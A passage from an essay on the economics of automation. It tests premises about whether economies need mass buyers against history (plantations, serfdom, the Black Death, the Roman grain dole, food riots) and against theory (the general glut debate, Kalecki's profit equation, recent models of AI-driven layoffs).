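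Taxes and rents owed in coin also created trade. A peasant had to sell part of his crop to pay them, whether or not he wanted anything from the market. Once there, he might buy a knife or a piece of cloth.

In medieval Europe, the rich could also lend their money to kings. The great Florentine banks of around 1300 did so heavily, though some kings were notorious for not repaying. Wickham explains that the banks expected to gain more from royal interest rates and political favours than from urban production and trade. He argues that they temporarily had more capital than the economy around them could use. Kings spent much of the borrowed money on food, horses and weapons for war, which added little to what the economy could later produce.

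### Plantations and their distant customers

The Caribbean sugar colonies came close to having a workforce that bought nothing. In 1789 about nine in ten inhabitants of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, were enslaved. Cantillon describes a slave-worked estate where the owner sets aside land or food for the workers and their children, who need never handle money. Caribbean planters likewise handed out provisions, or plots on which people had to grow their own food. But enslaved people in Jamaica sold produce from their plots at Sunday markets, and the planter Edward Long estimated in 1774 that they held about a fifth of the island's coin.

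The workers who made the sugar bought very little compared with its value, yet production grew for most of the eighteenth century. It could grow without their demand because people across the Atlantic were buying more sugar. In *Sweetness and Power* (1985), the anthropologist Sidney Mintz reports that consumption in England and Wales rose from about 4 pounds per person in the first decade of the eighteenth century to about 18 a century later. By then labourers were drinking it in their tea.

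The colonies did not need their own workers as customers because they had millions of customers elsewhere. The Polish estates that fed Dutch towns also relied on foreign customers, on a smaller scale. A single company or country can likewise automate its workforce and sell to wage earners abroad, but the whole world cannot, because it has no foreign buyers. Plantations show that an economy's workers and customers can be entirely different people, but they are not a precedent for an economy without a mass of customers anywhere.

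### Ordinary people as customers

Wickham argues that medieval lords generally left peasants something to spend. In thirteenth-century England, rents were well below what landlords could have charged, and peasants used hundreds of rural markets, where they sold produce to pay their rent and bought ironwork and, increasingly, cloth. In Tuscany, pottery made in towns reached more and more country households over the same century. Yet around 1100 the peasants of Cliviano, in the Apennines, complained that "lords take everything", and many historians more or less agreed with them into the 1970s.

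He still argues in the 2021 article that lords were the most reliable customers for goods made in towns. Peasants bought cloth and pots eagerly when these were cheap, but they could make most of them at home or get them from a neighbour who worked part-time at a craft, so a city weaver could never count on their custom. When Italian cloth lost its foreign markets to English competition after 1600, rural demand was too small to replace them, and Italy's commercial economy shrank. Lords' demand had a different limit, because there were few lords, however much each of them spent.

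Wickham gives peasants a larger role in his 2023 book on the years 950 to 1180. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the book, *The Donkey and the Boat*, demand from at least some better-off peasants was a main driver of growth in every region he studied, from Egypt to northern Italy, as was the local power of the state. Engelsberg Ideas' *Rethinking the medieval Mediterranean* adds that the growing trade in clothes, tools and ceramics followed routes that elites and tax collectors had already established. So lords and states may have opened markets that peasants later enlarged.

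Ghosh (2023), in *Chris Wickham on 'The Economic Logic of Medieval Societies'*, accepts that lords' demand dominated until about 1200. He argues that from the thirteenth century onwards the countryside became more unequal and more people had too little land to feed themselves. They had to buy food and other necessities, and demand from outside the elite grew large enough to rival that of the lords. On this account, mass purchasing power did not require mass prosperity, because a landless labourer may be poorer than a peasant with a farm but buys bread more regularly.

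Rome also had popular markets. New Books Network's *Kim Bowes, "Surviving Rome"* describes working people there as the makers of a "consumer revolution". They bought a wider range of food and drink, along with pots, jugs and jewellery. Owen notes that these wares were highly standardised, which suggests that makers produced them cheaply for many buyers. Conversations with Tyler's introduction to its interview with Bowes mentions peppercorns from thousands of miles away and gold coins in everyday use. Bowes also argues that this commerce provided the tax base that kept the empire running. If so, the army's purchases depended partly on what ordinary people bought and sold.

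Scheidel and Friesen are more cautious, attributing most of the physical evidence of Roman prosperity to the richest tenth of the population, whose possessions are easier for archaeologists to find. But they also estimate that people below the middling group had 42% to 49% of the middle layer of income, which paid for cheap comforts.

The clearest exceptions to premise 2 are Holland and England between about 1600 and 1800. Both were unusually rich for their time. Scheidel and Friesen cite an estimate of $1,381 per person for the Netherlands in 1600, compared with the $900 that Alfani and colleagues use for Rome. The Netherlands was also the first country on record where farming employed less than half the population. Wage labour had spread in both places, so more people had to buy what peasants elsewhere grew or made for themselves.

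In *The Birth of a Consumer Society* (1982), Neil McKendrick, John Brewer and J. H. Plumb argued that eighteenth-century England went through a consumer revolution. McKendrick explained it mainly by imitation. Servants copied their employers, and the potter Josiah Wedgwood courted aristocratic customers because he expected the middle classes to follow them. Cantillon believed something similar about farmers and lords. If McKendrick was right, the rich shaped demand well beyond their own purchases. But Lorna Weatherill studied inventories of the possessions of people who died between 1660 and 1760, and found that some merchants and tradesmen were more likely than the gentry to own new kinds of household goods, so they can't simply have been copying the gentry. Inventories seldom cover the poorest households, so they reveal much more about shopkeepers and farmers than about labourers.

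Jan de Vries, in *The Industrious Revolution* (2008), tries to explain why the same kind of evidence shows Dutch and English households of fairly modest means leaving behind more and better goods over time, even though a day's wage bought little more or even less. He argues that families worked more. They took fewer holidays, women and children did more paid work, and households stopped making some things at home and earned money to buy them instead. Historians still dispute when this change happened and how large it was, partly because some families may have worked longer only to keep up with the price of bread. Either way, these households paid for their purchases by selling more labour, which they could do only as long as someone wanted to buy it.

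## How these societies lasted, and what the rich needed from the poor

Premise 3, that societies with a poor majority lasted for centuries, is true. Emperors ruled in Rome for about five hundred years, the Han dynasty ruled China for about four hundred with one collapse in between, and Russian serfdom lasted from the mid-seventeenth century to 1861. Coercion, soldiers, relief and custom all helped keep peasants working for lords whom they greatly outnumbered. Most of these arrangements existed because the rich needed something from the poor.

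### Why some lords needed serfs

A landlord can sometimes collect rent without forcing people to work. On the invented estate, each family harvests 10 sacks and needs 7 to live. If lords own all the land for miles around, a family has nowhere better to go, and the lord can charge rent without restricting anyone's movements. But if equally good land lies free across the river, the family can move there and keep all 10 sacks, so the lord can collect rent only by stopping them from leaving.

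In *The Causes of Slavery*, Domar (1969) used this reasoning to argue that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so few people there could live on rent. Western Europe around 1300 had landlords and a growing number of free peasants, because population growth had used up most of the spare land. Muscovy had landlords and plenty of land, and its peasants lost their freedom.

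Domar took the Muscovite case from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars on its western and southern borders, and it reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms during Ivan the Terrible's war for Livonia. Taxes could not pay for such forces, so the state gave its soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. The land was worth little without those peasants, and after Moscow began to conquer the Volga in 1552, many left the old central districts for better soil. Magnates lured others away from the soldiers' estates with privileges and protection. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually stopped peasants from moving, and the peasantry, free before 1550, had become serfs a hundred years later. Well into the nineteenth century, Russian novelists described a landowner's standing by the number of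 male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned the size of his estate.

Domar also worked out when an owner would prefer free workers. Let F be what a free worker produces and S what a slave produces, and let w be the free worker's wage and u the slave's upkeep. Free labour is the better deal for the owner only if

F − S > w − u

Better tools may widen the gap in output, but they also tend to raise wages, so technical progress does not reliably end slavery. The cotton gin, for example, made American slavery more profitable. Crowding ends slavery more reliably. When there are so many people that a free worker's wage falls almost to a slave's upkeep, there is no point in owning slaves, and in Domar's words "they become free provided they stay poor". A landlord in a crowded country still needs workers but can easily replace any one of them, so they accept his terms without the laws that Muscovy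 needed.

### Armed force

Owners and rulers turned to violence when people refused to work or obey. Spartacus led tens of thousands of slaves in a revolt across Italy from 73 BCE, and the Roman commander Crassus needed about eight legions to defeat them. The ancient historian Appian reports that Crassus crucified some 6,000 captives along the road from Capua to Rome. Italy never had another slave revolt on that scale.

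Violence of this kind was expensive, since the captives had been valuable property and the legions had to be fed and paid. It also depended on soldiers who were mostly poor themselves, and most rulers had to recruit from the same population they might later want to suppress. Muscovy dealt with that problem by turning its soldiers into landlords, which gave each a personal interest in keeping peasants in place.

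### The Roman grain dole

Feeding the poor could cost a government less than using soldiers to control them. Rome sold subsidised grain to citizens in the capital from 123 BCE and gave it away from 58 BCE. Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, reports that Caesar cut the number of recipients from 320,000 to 150,000. The number later rose again, to a little more than 200,000 in 2 BCE, according to Augustus's own record, *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*. Recipients and their families came to about 520,000 people, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feeding the City*, in a city of between 790,000 and 1,090,000. About half to two-thirds of residents therefore lived in households that received free grain.

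Each recipient got five modii of wheat a month, or about 400 kilograms a year. That was roughly one person's subsistence, so a man with a wife and children still had to earn money. The rations for all 200,000 recipients came to about 80,000 tons a year, less than 0.2% of the income that Scheidel and Friesen estimate for the empire in the mid-second century.

The dole excluded the poorest. Slaves and foreigners got nothing, and neither did the peasants of Egypt and North Africa, who grew much of the grain and handed it over as tax or rent. *Augustus and the Plebs* (Ancient Roman History 31-14) describes the recipients as a privileged group. They benefited from living close to the government, because an emperor had more to fear from a hungry crowd in Rome than from a hungry village on the Nile.

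Suetonius, in *The Life of Augustus*, quotes Augustus as saying that he had wanted to abolish the grain dole because people who relied on it neglected farming. He kept it because he was sure that someone would bring it back "through desire for popular favour". The dole is good evidence that a state can give food to hundreds of thousands of people for centuries without requiring them to work. But those people and their families were only about 1% of the empire's population, and everyone who grew the grain was outside that group.

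### Custom and the price of bread

In eighteenth-century England many poor people believed they had a right to bread at a fair price, and many magistrates partly agreed. In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, E. P. Thompson (1971) called this belief the moral economy of the poor, meaning a shared, traditional view of what farmers, dealers, millers and bakers could decently do. When prices were high, a labourer's family might spend more than half its budget on bread. If dealers then held grain back or sent it out of the district, crowds stopped the carts and sold the grain at what they considered a fair price.

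In Gloucestershire in 1766, crowds of weavers, labourers and apprentices went from farm to farm and asked the farmers to thresh their wheat and sell it for five shillings a bushel. The crowds sold flour, cheese and bacon at prices they set themselves and generally gave the owners the money. When the sheriff lectured one large party on its misdeeds, the men put down their cudgels, listened patiently, shouted "God Save the King" and went back to setting prices. Thompson notes that such crowds were copying, sometimes very closely, what the government had told magistrates to do during shortages between 1580 and 1630. At that time magistrates could inspect barns and order farmers to send grain to market.

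The Gloucestershire crowd wanted bread it could afford, and did not challenge the king, the sheriff or the farmers' right to payment. Authorities often gave way to such demands because troops could take days to arrive, their officers disliked the work, and a magistrate who called them in had to live among his neighbours after they left. In 1773 the mayor of Penryn in Cornwall, faced with 300 angry tin miners, let them have grain for a third less than it had cost its owners. In December 1800 Parliament banned millers from making anything but wholemeal flour. Women in Sussex cut up a miller's sifting cloth, and Parliament repealed the law within two months.

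Religious belief could also strengthen the authorities. In the seventeenth century, many people took a bad harvest as a judgement of God. A government that proclaimed days of fasting and punished drunkards and grain dealers could therefore come out of a shortage better regarded than before, according to an argument by John Walter and Keith Wrightson that Thompson (1991) cites in *Customs in Common*.

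It is uncertain whether riots lowered prices. Thompson thinks price-setting was probably self-defeating in the short run, because frightened farmers stayed away from market and other districts went short. He suggests that the threat of riot mattered more, since it could restrain dealers even in ordinary years. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe the prices dealers would have charged without that threat.

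### What owners needed from the majority

Landowners and rulers needed at least four things that only large numbers of ordinary people could supply.

| What they needed | What they used it for | How people could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Field labour | Food and rent | Moving to another lord or to free land |
| Soldiers | Conquest, defence and order at home | Refusing to serve, deserting or changing sides |
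| Taxes | Armies, officials and grain for the capital | Hiding from the assessors |
| Consent | Governing without troops in every village | Rioting, or freeing arrested neighbours |

People could use such a need as leverage only if they could act together or leave. According to Roman tradition, the plebeians (ordinary citizens) walked out of the city in 494 BCE, when the ruling patricians needed them for a war, and came back only after winning their own officials, the tribunes. The surviving accounts date from centuries later and much of the story is probably legend, but Roman writers over four hundred years found it believable that a ruling class would make concessions to get its soldiers back.

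A single peasant had far less bargaining power. It depended on how hard he was to replace, so he had especially little where others were waiting for his land.

### England after the Black Death

The plague made survivors harder to replace. It reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed between 30% and 50% of the people of Europe and the Middle East over the next five years, according to research quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022). The fields and buildings remained, so English lords who had once chosen among many people wanting land now had empty holdings, and their remaining tenants could look for better terms elsewhere.

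Edward III's government tried to prevent this by law. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 ordered workers to accept pre-plague wages and required people under sixty with no other means of support to work for whoever wanted them. Special justices fined thousands of people for taking higher wages. Employers also broke the law, since lords would rather overpay than lose the harvest.

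For about two decades after the plague, pay rose less than the shortage of workers would suggest. Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, in *In-kind Wages and Labour Relations in the Middle Ages*, studied famuli, the permanent farm servants on English manors, who received part of their pay in kind. Their pay stagnated until the 1370s and then rose sharply. The labour laws may have caused some of the delay, but food was also expensive until the mid-1370s. A labourer's daily pay in the 1440s bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague, according to the usual series of day wages.

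Yearly incomes probably rose by less than day wages. A day wage is what a man earned when he had work, and historians don't know how many days he worked. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) instead used payments to workers hired by the year, and found that estimates based on day wages overstate medieval incomes.

Many landlords had to give way. According to *Plagued by dear labour*, manorial records of the late fourteenth century are full of despondent reports, and some lords abandoned their holdings while others accepted almost any terms peasants offered.

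To pay for war with France, the government also imposed a poll tax of a shilling a head on everyone over fifteen in 1380, its third in four years. About a third fewer people appeared on the tax rolls than in 1377, mostly because of evasion. In June 1381 rebels from Essex and Kent entered London and killed the chancellor and the treasurer. They asked the fourteen-year-old Richard II for an end to serfdom, a rent of fourpence an acre, and the right to work for others only by free agreement, which would have cancelled the labour laws. Richard agreed, then revoked his promises a few weeks later when he was back in control.

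The revolt failed, but medieval governments did not try another such tax on the whole population. English serfdom mostly disappeared over the next century without any law to abolish it. Tenants moved and bargained, and gained much of what the rebels had fought for.

Domar admits that his hypothesis is of little use here. Land had become abundant again, so lords had good reason to bring serfdom back. He considered whether sheep, which need few workers, had saved the peasants from serfdom, but legal exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in weight in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. His best guess is that landowners never united behind strict enforcement, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted people to be free to move and those who had lost few did not.

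### Why serfdom tightened in the east

Lords in much of eastern Europe could act together more easily. Polish nobles used their control of parliament to restrict peasants' movement in 1496, and in 1520 to require at least one day of unpaid labour a week from each holding. Many lords later demanded three days or more. Historians call this the second serfdom. In 1976 Robert Brenner used it to argue against the view that a shortage of people had freed western peasants, since in the east coercion had increased as the population fell.

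*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that can produce either result. An employer can spend money on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated papers, friendly courts and anything else that leaves a worker worse off for refusing a job. If a worker could get v elsewhere and the amount of coercion is g, the worker gets only v − g by refusing, so the employer doesn't have to offer more than that.

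Coercion is most profitable when the employer wants a lot of effort. To get it he has to reward success, and people who work hard succeed often, so he has to pay often. Threats let him pay less each time.

When workers become scarce, the goods they make become more expensive, which makes their effort more valuable and coercion more profitable. But towns and other employers also offer workers better terms, and in the model this leads employers to demand less effort and use less coercion. Coercion increases only if the price of the goods rises by more than the value of the workers' alternatives.

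Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that serfs' alternatives improved more in the west, where runaways could find work in towns. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western buyers paid well for grain. They call this explanation plausible but don't test it.

Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* tests part of the theory on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. On balance, more land per worker meant more coercion, as Domar would expect, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. The villages were all in one society that already had serfdom, so their political setting was roughly the same, and comparing them can't explain why some countries had serfdom and others did not. But the comparison does show that scarce workers could be worse off where lords had the power to hold them. An English labourer could turn down a low wage because someone in the next village would hire him,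 but if a Bohemian serf was just as hard to replace, his lord had more reason to keep him from leaving.

### Revolts, plagues and wars

Open revolt seldom changed who owned the land. French nobles crushed the Jacquerie peasant rising within weeks in 1358, and in the German Peasants' War of 1524–25 the princes' armies killed perhaps 100,000 people. But Catalan peasants got rid of their worst servile dues in 1486, in return for payment, after two wars in which the crown partly sided with them. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue won their freedom and then independence between 1791 and 1804.

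Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often revolts in general succeeded, partly because massacres were better recorded than quiet concessions. For *Lust for Liberty* (2006), Samuel Cohn collected more than a thousand cases from Italy, France and Flanders between 1200 and 1425, and found that many rebels won at least some of what they wanted. But most of these revolts took place in towns and concerned taxes or political rights, so they are weak evidence that peasants could take land from lords.

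Walter Scheidel, who helped to produce the estimates of Roman incomes, argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform a society, the collapse of states, or lethal epidemics. In wartime Japan, the richest 1%'s share of reported income fell from 19.9% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945. Scheidel thinks that ordinary peasant revolts, elections and economic crises rarely had comparable effects on their own.

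In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), Daniel Waldenström disputes the idea that only catastrophes reduced inequality in the modern West. He finds that the share of wealth held by the rich fell mainly because ordinary households built up wealth in houses and pensions, and that this continued through decades of peace. Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, also became much more equal. The objection is serious, but it concerns roughly the past century, when ordinary people had votes and rising wages.

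Epidemics also reduced inequality less reliably than the Black Death suggests. Guido Alfani found that the plague of 1629–30 killed about a third of the people of northern Italy but did little to reduce inequality there. By then rich families had adopted forms of inheritance that kept their estates undivided.

In several of these cases, ordinary people gained because someone needed them. Plague raised wages because landowners still needed people to work their fields. Governments in the world wars needed millions of soldiers and factory workers and had reason to promise them something in return. The households Waldenström describes bought their houses and pensions largely out of wages. The collapse of a state can reduce inequality even when nobody needs ordinary people, because the rich lose the offices and property that made them rich. But most other people usually become poorer too.

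### What lasting meant for the people

A society can last for centuries while most of its members die young. Roger Bagnall and Bruce Frier, who studied census returns from Roman Egypt, put life expectancy at birth in the low to middle twenties. Societies could also last without much growth. English incomes did rise between 1290 and 1688, but only by about 0.2% a year.

Even the higher incomes after the Black Death depended partly on people continuing to die young. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, report that the gains lasted in only some parts of Europe. In others, births rose and deaths fell, and population growth eventually undid the gains. One theory they discuss for the regions where the gains lasted is that better-off people bought more goods made in towns, so the towns grew, and towns were so unhealthy that they held the population down.

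People sometimes starved without revolting. Thompson points out that food riots took place where there was still grain to seize and where people felt they had a little power. Those in the worst famines often had neither. A historian he quotes says that the poor in north-west England "starved to death quietly" in the 1590s and 1620s. During the Bengal famine of 1770, peasants sold their cattle, their tools and finally their children, and then ate leaves and grass.

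In 1847, the Queen's speech to Parliament praised the Irish for bearing famine with "patience and resignation". About a million people died in the famine. It also bankrupted many landlords, but new landlords bought their estates, and most Irish farmers went on paying rent for decades.

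## Whether the spending of a few can buy everything an economy makes

Premise 4 is that an automated economy could do without mass buyers by selling its output to owners and the state, or by reinvesting it. Economists argued over much the same question after the Napoleonic Wars, when British manufacturers had full warehouses and too few customers. They disagreed about whether a country could suffer a general glut, meaning too much of nearly everything at once.

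### The dispute over gluts

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803) that a general glut, an excess of goods across the whole economy, was impossible. People make things to sell so that they can buy other things, and production therefore creates the income to buy what it produces. Hatters may make too many hats, but then some other trade has made too little. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, agreed.

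Whether everything sells depends on what owners do with their profits. HET Website's *The General Glut Controversy* describes an economy with two industries, one making consumer goods and the other making machines. Workers spend all their wages on consumer goods, and owners spend all their profits on machines. Sales of machines therefore equal the profits of both industries. The machine industry's revenue also equals its own wages plus its own profits, so the profits of the consumer goods industry must equal the wages of the machine industry. This means the two industries' wages together are just enough to buy all the consumer goods. If landlords also spend all their rent on consumer goods, everything still sells. The number of buyers makes no difference as long as all income is spent.

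The Genevan economist Simonde de Sismondi doubted that things worked out so neatly. The Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg, who later retold the debate, wrote that England's first crisis prompted the social criticism in his *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819). Sismondi imagined machines that let 1,000 workers make the stockings that 100,000 people had knitted by hand. Customers pay the old price for slightly finer stockings, which gives work to another 100, and 100 more build and repair the machines. The money that used to support 100,000 people now supports 1,200. Sismondi thought that no manufacturer considered what this did to the country, because each only wanted to sell a little cheaper than his rivals.

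Sismondi also summarised how the two sides explained the unsold goods, in a passage Luxemburg quotes. One side said the country had produced too much and should wait for buyers to use up the surplus. The other said it had produced too little. It argued that only half the warehouses were full, and that if manufacturers filled the other half, they could exchange the new goods for the old.

Thomas Malthus published his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1820, and intended it from the first as an answer to Ricardo (Sraffa and Dobb, 2005, *Editor’s Intro to Ricardo’s Notes on Malthus*). Malthus argued that workers could not buy everything they made, because an employer has to sell the goods for more than he paid in wages. Employers could afford the rest, he thought, but preferred to save and expand production, which added still more goods. He concluded that a country needed people who consumed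 without producing anything for sale, such as landlords, their servants, soldiers and officials. Ricardo replied that such people helped manufacturers about as much as a fire in the warehouse would.

Both sides considered what would happen if machines did everything. Sismondi wrote that if wealth were all that mattered, the ideal would be a king alone on his island, turning a crank while automata did all of England's work. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines could do all the work, nobody could consume anything unless he was a capitalist who could buy or hire a machine. Neither picture involves a glut. The king would make only what he wanted, but an automated economy with many owners could have a glut, because each owner would produce for sale and have to guess what the others would buy.

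### Why agrarian crises were not gluts

Agrarian history offers little evidence on this dispute, because most crises before the nineteenth century began with too little food. Suppose the harvest on the invented estate falls from 1,000 sacks to 750. The families still need 700, so losing a quarter of the grain cuts the surplus by five-sixths. The lord dismisses his masons and his tailor because he has too little left to pay them.

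The French historian Ernest Labrousse found a similar sequence in eighteenth-century France. A bad harvest made bread expensive, families spent nearly everything on it and stopped buying cloth, and weavers lost work just when food cost most. Merchants might then have had unsold cloth, but the cause was a shortage of grain. Farmers did sometimes produce too much of one crop, as French winegrowers did around 1780, but Say's theory allows for a surplus of a single good.

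A shortfall in demand could also do only limited damage to such an economy. If the lord had buried his rent in a chest, the tailor would have lost his living, but the families would have kept eating their own grain. The long survival of agrarian societies is therefore weak evidence that an automated economy, where nearly all output would be for sale, would be safe from gluts.

### What owners would have to spend

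The Polish economist Michał Kalecki, who developed a theory of demand independently of John Maynard Keynes in the 1930s, found a simple way to work out how much owners would have to spend. Leave out the state and foreign trade, and assume that workers spend everything they earn. Let W be wages, P profits, C owners' consumption and I investment. All income is either wages or profits, and all sales are to workers, to owners or to firms that are investing, so

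W + P = W + C + I

and therefore

P = C + I

Profits equal what owners consume plus what they invest. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, derived this from Marx. Workers who make goods for workers can buy only as much of their own output as their wages allow. Their employers can profit only by selling the rest to workers who make machines and luxuries, and those workers' industries depend on owners' spending.

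The equation alone does not show whether spending determines profits or the reverse. Kalecki argued that spending determines profits, because owners can decide how much to invest and consume next year but not how much they will sell.

Suppose an economy can produce 100 a year. Workers earn and spend 60, and owners consume 15 and invest 25, so everything sells. Then automation cuts wages to 5.

| | Before automation | Owners spend as before | Owners buy everything | State taxes owners and pays transfers |
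|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Transfers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Owners' consumption and investment | 40 | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| Output sold | 100 | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Profits before tax | 40 | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Profits after tax | 40 | 40 | 95 | 40 |

If owners still spend 40, only 45 of the 100 sells. Owners save 55 in wages but lose 55 in sales, so as a group they gain nothing from automation. To sell all 100, owners, the state or foreigners have to spend 55 more. If the extra spending came entirely from owners' consumption, that consumption would have to rise from 15 to 70.

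The last column complicates the earlier argument that owners give up goods when they fund transfers. Compared with an economy in which owners buy everything themselves, the transfers leave them with 55 less. But compared with the slump in the second column, owners lose nothing, because nobody would otherwise have made the goods the transfers buy. Reich's appeal to the companies' self-interest therefore has some force in a slump, but not once owners want to buy the goods themselves.

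The state could also borrow the 55, and owners would collect government bonds instead of goods. Kalecki thought state spending, especially on weapons, helped keep Western factories busy after the Second World War. He noted that this spending adds to demand if the state borrows the money or taxes owners, but not if it taxes workers, who would have spent the money anyway. Borrowing on this scale would be hard to sustain, since the debt would grow each year by more than half of output. A single country could instead sell the 55 abroad, but the world as a whole could not.

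### Lower interest rates and lower prices

Economists before Keynes generally thought that the gap would close by itself. If owners saved more, they would have more money to lend, interest rates would fall, and firms would borrow and invest what the owners had not consumed. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Keynes and Kalecki independently saw a problem with this argument. Firms decide how much to invest, and they invest when they expect a profit. A firm that can sell only 45 of a possible 100 already has idle machines, so a cheap loan gives it little reason to buy more.

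Lower interest rates help somewhat. They make long-lived projects such as power stations cheaper to finance, and they raise the prices of shares and houses, which encourages their owners to spend. But central banks cannot push rates far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead.

Lower prices could in principle close the gap completely. If prices fell by 55%, the 45 that people spend would buy the whole output. But owners would have to keep spending 40 in money, and so buy more than twice as many goods as before. Kalecki assumed that owners plan their spending in real terms, deciding how many goods to buy rather than how much money to spend. Owners would then buy the same 40 units as before, and workers, whose wages total 5, would have to buy the other 60. For that to happen, prices would have to fall by about 92% with no cut in money wages. The few people who still had jobs would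 live very well, but anyone with neither wages nor savings could still buy nothing.

Falling prices can also make a slump worse. Debts stay fixed in money terms while borrowers' incomes shrink, and customers put off buying because they expect to pay less later.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, assumes that prices do adjust and everything sells, so a glut cannot occur. Households still consume less in a scenario where automation mainly displaces low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to move into skilled work, reduces the value of existing equipment and enriches only a few owners. Consumption rises instead when productivity gains are larger, old equipment loses less value and ownership is wider. A rough comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between these outcomes. Bayraktar chose several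 of the most important numbers to define the scenarios and did not estimate them, so the model is weak evidence about where the United States is heading, but it does show that an economy can sell everything it makes while most people become poorer.

### A slump or a permanent limit

Kalecki's equation sets no minimum number of buyers. A single household could in principle spend the whole 95, so selling the output does not logically require mass purchasing power. But owners might increase their spending too slowly, or never increase it enough.

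If factories built for a mass market were slow to switch to whatever owners want, the economy would slump in the meantime. The United States made one very large switch after the Second World War without mass unemployment. Federal spending fell from over 40% of output in 1944 to under 15% in 1947. Measured output dropped when arms production stopped, but unemployment stayed near 4%. However, households had jobs and wartime savings, and were eager to buy cars and houses. In the Great Depression, output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 even though the factories were intact, and it took most of a decade to recover.

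The slump could also last. Before automation, owners in the example consumed 15 of their 40 in profits, or 37.5%. If they keep consuming that share and investment stays at 25, profits stay at 40 and sales stay at 45 year after year. To sell everything while consuming the same share, owners would have to invest about 59, more than twice as much as before. The next section covers whether an economy could invest that much.

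Many economists treat a fall in investment as a temporary downturn around a path of growth. Kalecki saw no good reason for investment to return to that path, and thought it might settle at a level that only replaced worn-out equipment. He admitted that neither he nor anyone else had a satisfactory theory of what determines investment in the long run. Even a permanent slump of this kind would result from decisions by owners and governments, and a state could end it by taxing or borrowing. Production would continue, though at less than half of the machines' capacity.

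### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) works out how far competing firms would automate when each bears only a small part of the loss in demand it causes. Sismondi had described much the same behaviour in his stocking makers.

The model has N identical firms, which each choose what share of their tasks to automate. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the one before, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the firms' goods. When they lose their jobs, new work or benefits replace a fraction η of their lost wages. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the firms' goods by

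ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share total sales equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. It therefore automates a share

(s − ℓ/N) / k

of its tasks, whatever the others do. If the firms could choose together to maximise their combined profits, they would count the whole loss and automate only

(s − ℓ) / k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' goods, and new income replaces 30% of lost wages. If the wage is 1, then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. With k equal to 1 and a very large number of firms, each firm automates 70% of its tasks, twice the 35% that would maximize their combined profits. With seven firms, each automates 65%. A monopolist would automate 35%, because it would bear the whole loss.

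These numbers are illustrative, and the ratio is sensitive to them. If new work and benefits replaced 60% of lost wages, ℓ would fall to 0.2, and a large number of firms would automate 70% when 50% would be best.

Prices in the model fall until all the output sells, so firms lose revenue, and both workers and owners end up with less money than if the firms had held back. In the basic version the amount of goods stays the same, so people who buy with money from outside these firms get more for it. Part of what workers and owners lose therefore goes to these buyers, and the paper's measure of total surplus leaves out that gain.

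The basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the firms' goods. This is the most important assumption for premise 4, which supposes that owners' spending replaces workers' spending. In an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their profits in the sector, and each firm then behaves as if it had fewer rivals. With seven firms and the same numbers, the share they automate falls from 65% to about 61% if owners spend half their profits there, and to about 48% if they spend nine-tenths. The best joint rate stays at 35%, so the gap closes completely only as owners approach spending all their profits there. With a very large number of firms, spending half the profits makes almost no difference.

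They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss the firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With seven firms, this comes to 30% of a wage. They find that a universal basic income would raise living standards without changing how much firms automate, because a firm receives its share of the extra spending whether or not it replaces its workers. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, since the choice that maximises profit before the tax also maximises it after. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms would narrow the gap but not close it. A country that taxed automation alone might drive it abroad.

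The trap applies mainly to the transition. If automation were easy enough, with k at 0.35 or below in the illustration, firms would automate every task even if they decided together. Full automation lowers every firm's profits only if the lost spending exceeds the saving. When AI is nearly free, the saving is almost the whole wage, and workers can't have been spending more than their wages. Owners in a post-labour economy would therefore have little reason to regret full automation, at least for its effect on profits.

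### Two possible outcomes

Whether automation is a firm's best choice may sometimes depend on what other firms do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region of service firms, such as law and accounting offices, that can either keep a team of specialists working with AI or let AI replace part of the team. Keeping the team costs the same whether business is good or bad, but it lets the firm charge more and spend a smaller share of its sales on AI fees, which go to a company outside the region.

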